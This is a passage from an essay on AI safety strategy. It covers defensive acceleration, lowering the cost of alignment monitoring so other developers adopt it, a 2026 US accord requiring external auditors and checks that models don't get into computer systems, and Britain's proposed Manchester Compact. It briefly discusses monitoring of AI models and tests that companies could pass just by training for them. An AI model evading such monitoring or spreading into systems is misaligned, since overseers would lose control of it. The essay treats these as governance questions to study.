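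A reader objected that it would be hard to draw a clear line around AI that can do AI research. Forethought's essay suggests an answer by comparison with fraud, which is illegal even though no law lists every form of it. The comparison only partly works, because people who commit fraud usually know they are deceiving somebody, while a company could train a general programming assistant for honest reasons and end up with a capable AI engineer. Forethought also admits that outsiders might add the forbidden abilities to a permitted model with some further training.

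Governments would meanwhile use grants, prizes and promises to buy in advance to encourage what Forethought calls "artificial wisdom", which includes AI that forecasts events, analyses policies or finds agreements that benefit both sides. A country might even want its rivals to have AI that finds such agreements. Forethought would accept slightly more danger from harmful abilities in return for much more help from useful ones.

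Other people would put most of the effort into defence against AI and the technologies it makes possible, in line with the principle of differential technological development. The programmer Vitalik Buterin calls a similar approach "d/acc", roughly "defensive acceleration", and favours defences that many people can own over those that one authority controls. Such defences don't require other developers to cooperate.

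Scher and colleagues call this work noble but insufficient. They expect at least one catastrophic technology to be too difficult to defend against, and think defenders may fall behind for a while even where they eventually win. This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but a much weaker one against building any particular defence, since a society that can survive nine threats out of ten has fewer left to prevent by treaty.

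Nielsen's "litmus test" for choosing such work is whether it makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially for government and defence. He thinks the second kind is nearly always the better choice for one more person, because companies will pay for the first kind anyway. By this test, building an open tool that helps hospitals repair their software is a better choice than making a chatbot more reliable for business customers. But Nielsen admits that the test gets harder to pass as AI supplies more of the world's ingenuity, because even people who work on defence then have to buy that ingenuity from the companies.

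A more basic criticism is that nobody can predict which technologies will protect people. Nielsen gives several examples. A country could vaccinate only its own people and then use the disease as a weapon, much as invaders immune to smallpox reportedly infected native populations on purpose. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or they might let companies and governments influence users' thoughts. Some people see artificially cooling the climate as protection against global warming, but Bostrom has listed some forms of it among the technologies to avoid. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom also recommended surveillance to reduce risk, though many people regard surveillance as a tool of tyranny.

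This uncertainty can greatly reduce the value of such work. If a project has a 60% chance of reducing some danger by one unit and a 40% chance of increasing it by one, its expected benefit is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units, a fifth of the one unit its supporters promise. A modest project with a certain benefit of 0.3 units would be better. Nielsen recommends caution, with regular reassessment by independent people who disagree with one another. He prefers this to giving up such long-range judgements and dealing with problems as they appear.

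The criticism is strongest against judgements about distant technologies such as superintelligence. Nobody seriously doubts that flame-retardant building materials or safer aircraft make people safer. So the criticism supports spending on familiar defences more than it supports a company's claim that its next model will, on balance, make the world safer.

### Making alignment easy to copy

In a comment on Casper's essay, Steve Byrnes compared alignment methods with biosafety level 4 equipment, the strictest kind for handling dangerous germs. He complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology was still studying possible pandemic viruses under much weaker precautions. That doesn't mean inventing the equipment was a waste of time. Byrnes wants some people to make it as cheap and easy to use as possible, others to persuade laboratories to use it, others to argue that nobody should do the most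 dangerous research at present, and others to stop terrorists.

For AI, the first of these jobs means lowering the alignment tax for other developers. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, increases the computing power required by about 20%. If someone published a way to do the same monitoring with a 2% increase, every developer would have less reason to skip it, and regulators could require it with less resistance. The method would also have to work on models built differently, without the inventor's help.

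This strategy supports alignment research without accepting the later-alignment justification. It gives a reason to produce and publish methods, which many researchers can do with existing models. It could justify building a more capable model first only if the method can't be developed without one and the developer can show that the method is likely to spread.

Casper replied to Byrnes that alignment solutions should exist, but that the leading companies give them more attention than their usefulness deserves. Casper also raised the familiar worry that progress on alignment brings powerful AI closer. In the monitoring example, a company that already accepts the 20% overhead could use the computing power it saves to run about 18% more of everything else (1.20 ÷ 1.02), including experiments on new capabilities. The safety benefit is clearest when the method is adopted by developers who would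 otherwise have gone without monitoring.

The strategy also needs rules or defences to deal with developers who would not accept the protection on any terms, and with owners who would misuse an obedient AI.

### What governments have agreed to so far

The American government has mostly asked companies to regulate themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that centres on independent audits and strong internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

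In December the signatories accepted some deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, lists SpaceX among them in place of xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce by then how they will check that their models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. They promised minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have independent board members review their compliance by the same date.

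These are useful steps towards rules for developers, but they don't address step 2, because the published deadlines don't require anyone to slow down. They don't affect step 3 much either. The signatories already include the companies most willing to discuss safety. Microsoft and Amazon also build models but have not signed, and neither have the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. An auditor in California can't examine a model that someone has downloaded from one of these Chinese companies and modified.

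Britain wants an international agreement. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposes a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. Britain will lead the group in 2027. The compact would have four parts:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
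- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact would cover more of the right countries than the American accord does, if they agreed to it. It is still a proposal, and its first part would require something that Britain's own AI Security Institute says nobody can yet guarantee for more powerful systems. The compact contains no limit on training like the one Scher and colleagues want. The institute will publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may show whether the compact would ever require a developer to stop.

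Britain is also strengthening its own defences. In November a cyberattack hit its work and pensions ministry, and the government suspects that the attackers used AI tools. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the latest budget provides another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A planned law would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Britain can do all of this without another country's consent, which may be why these measures are moving faster than the compact.

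### Choosing what to work on

Collective restraint needs engineers who can build sensors and network taps that neither side can fool, and people who can find undeclared chips. Under the draft treaty, many AI scientists who do none of this work would also have to accept interviews with inspectors and legal limits on what they study, which is a lot to ask of a profession used to choosing its own questions.

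Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but disagrees with advocates who would give up technical safety research for it. Such research could help if restraint fails, and it is still needed to make use of the time that successful restraint provides. He particularly wants researchers to learn how to automate alignment research safely, because human researchers are few and slow.

Rules that apply to every developer require people who can design tests that a company can't pass just by training for them. Six companies have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December, so there is immediate demand for people who can examine a leading model and are willing to report bad news about a client.

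Selective development requires researchers to predict who will use their results. They can get a second opinion from someone with no stake in the project, or choose work that would help against almost any attacker, such as making indoor air cleaner. Nielsen warns that such work often brings less money and prestige than a job on AI models.

Someone who wants to make alignment easy to copy should judge a method by how much it helps other developers. That means publishing it, trying it on models from several companies, and reporting what a small team would need to use it. A researcher at a leading company could first ask whether their employer would let them publish a method that helped competitors. If not, the work may still make the company's own models safer, but it won't help other developers do the same.
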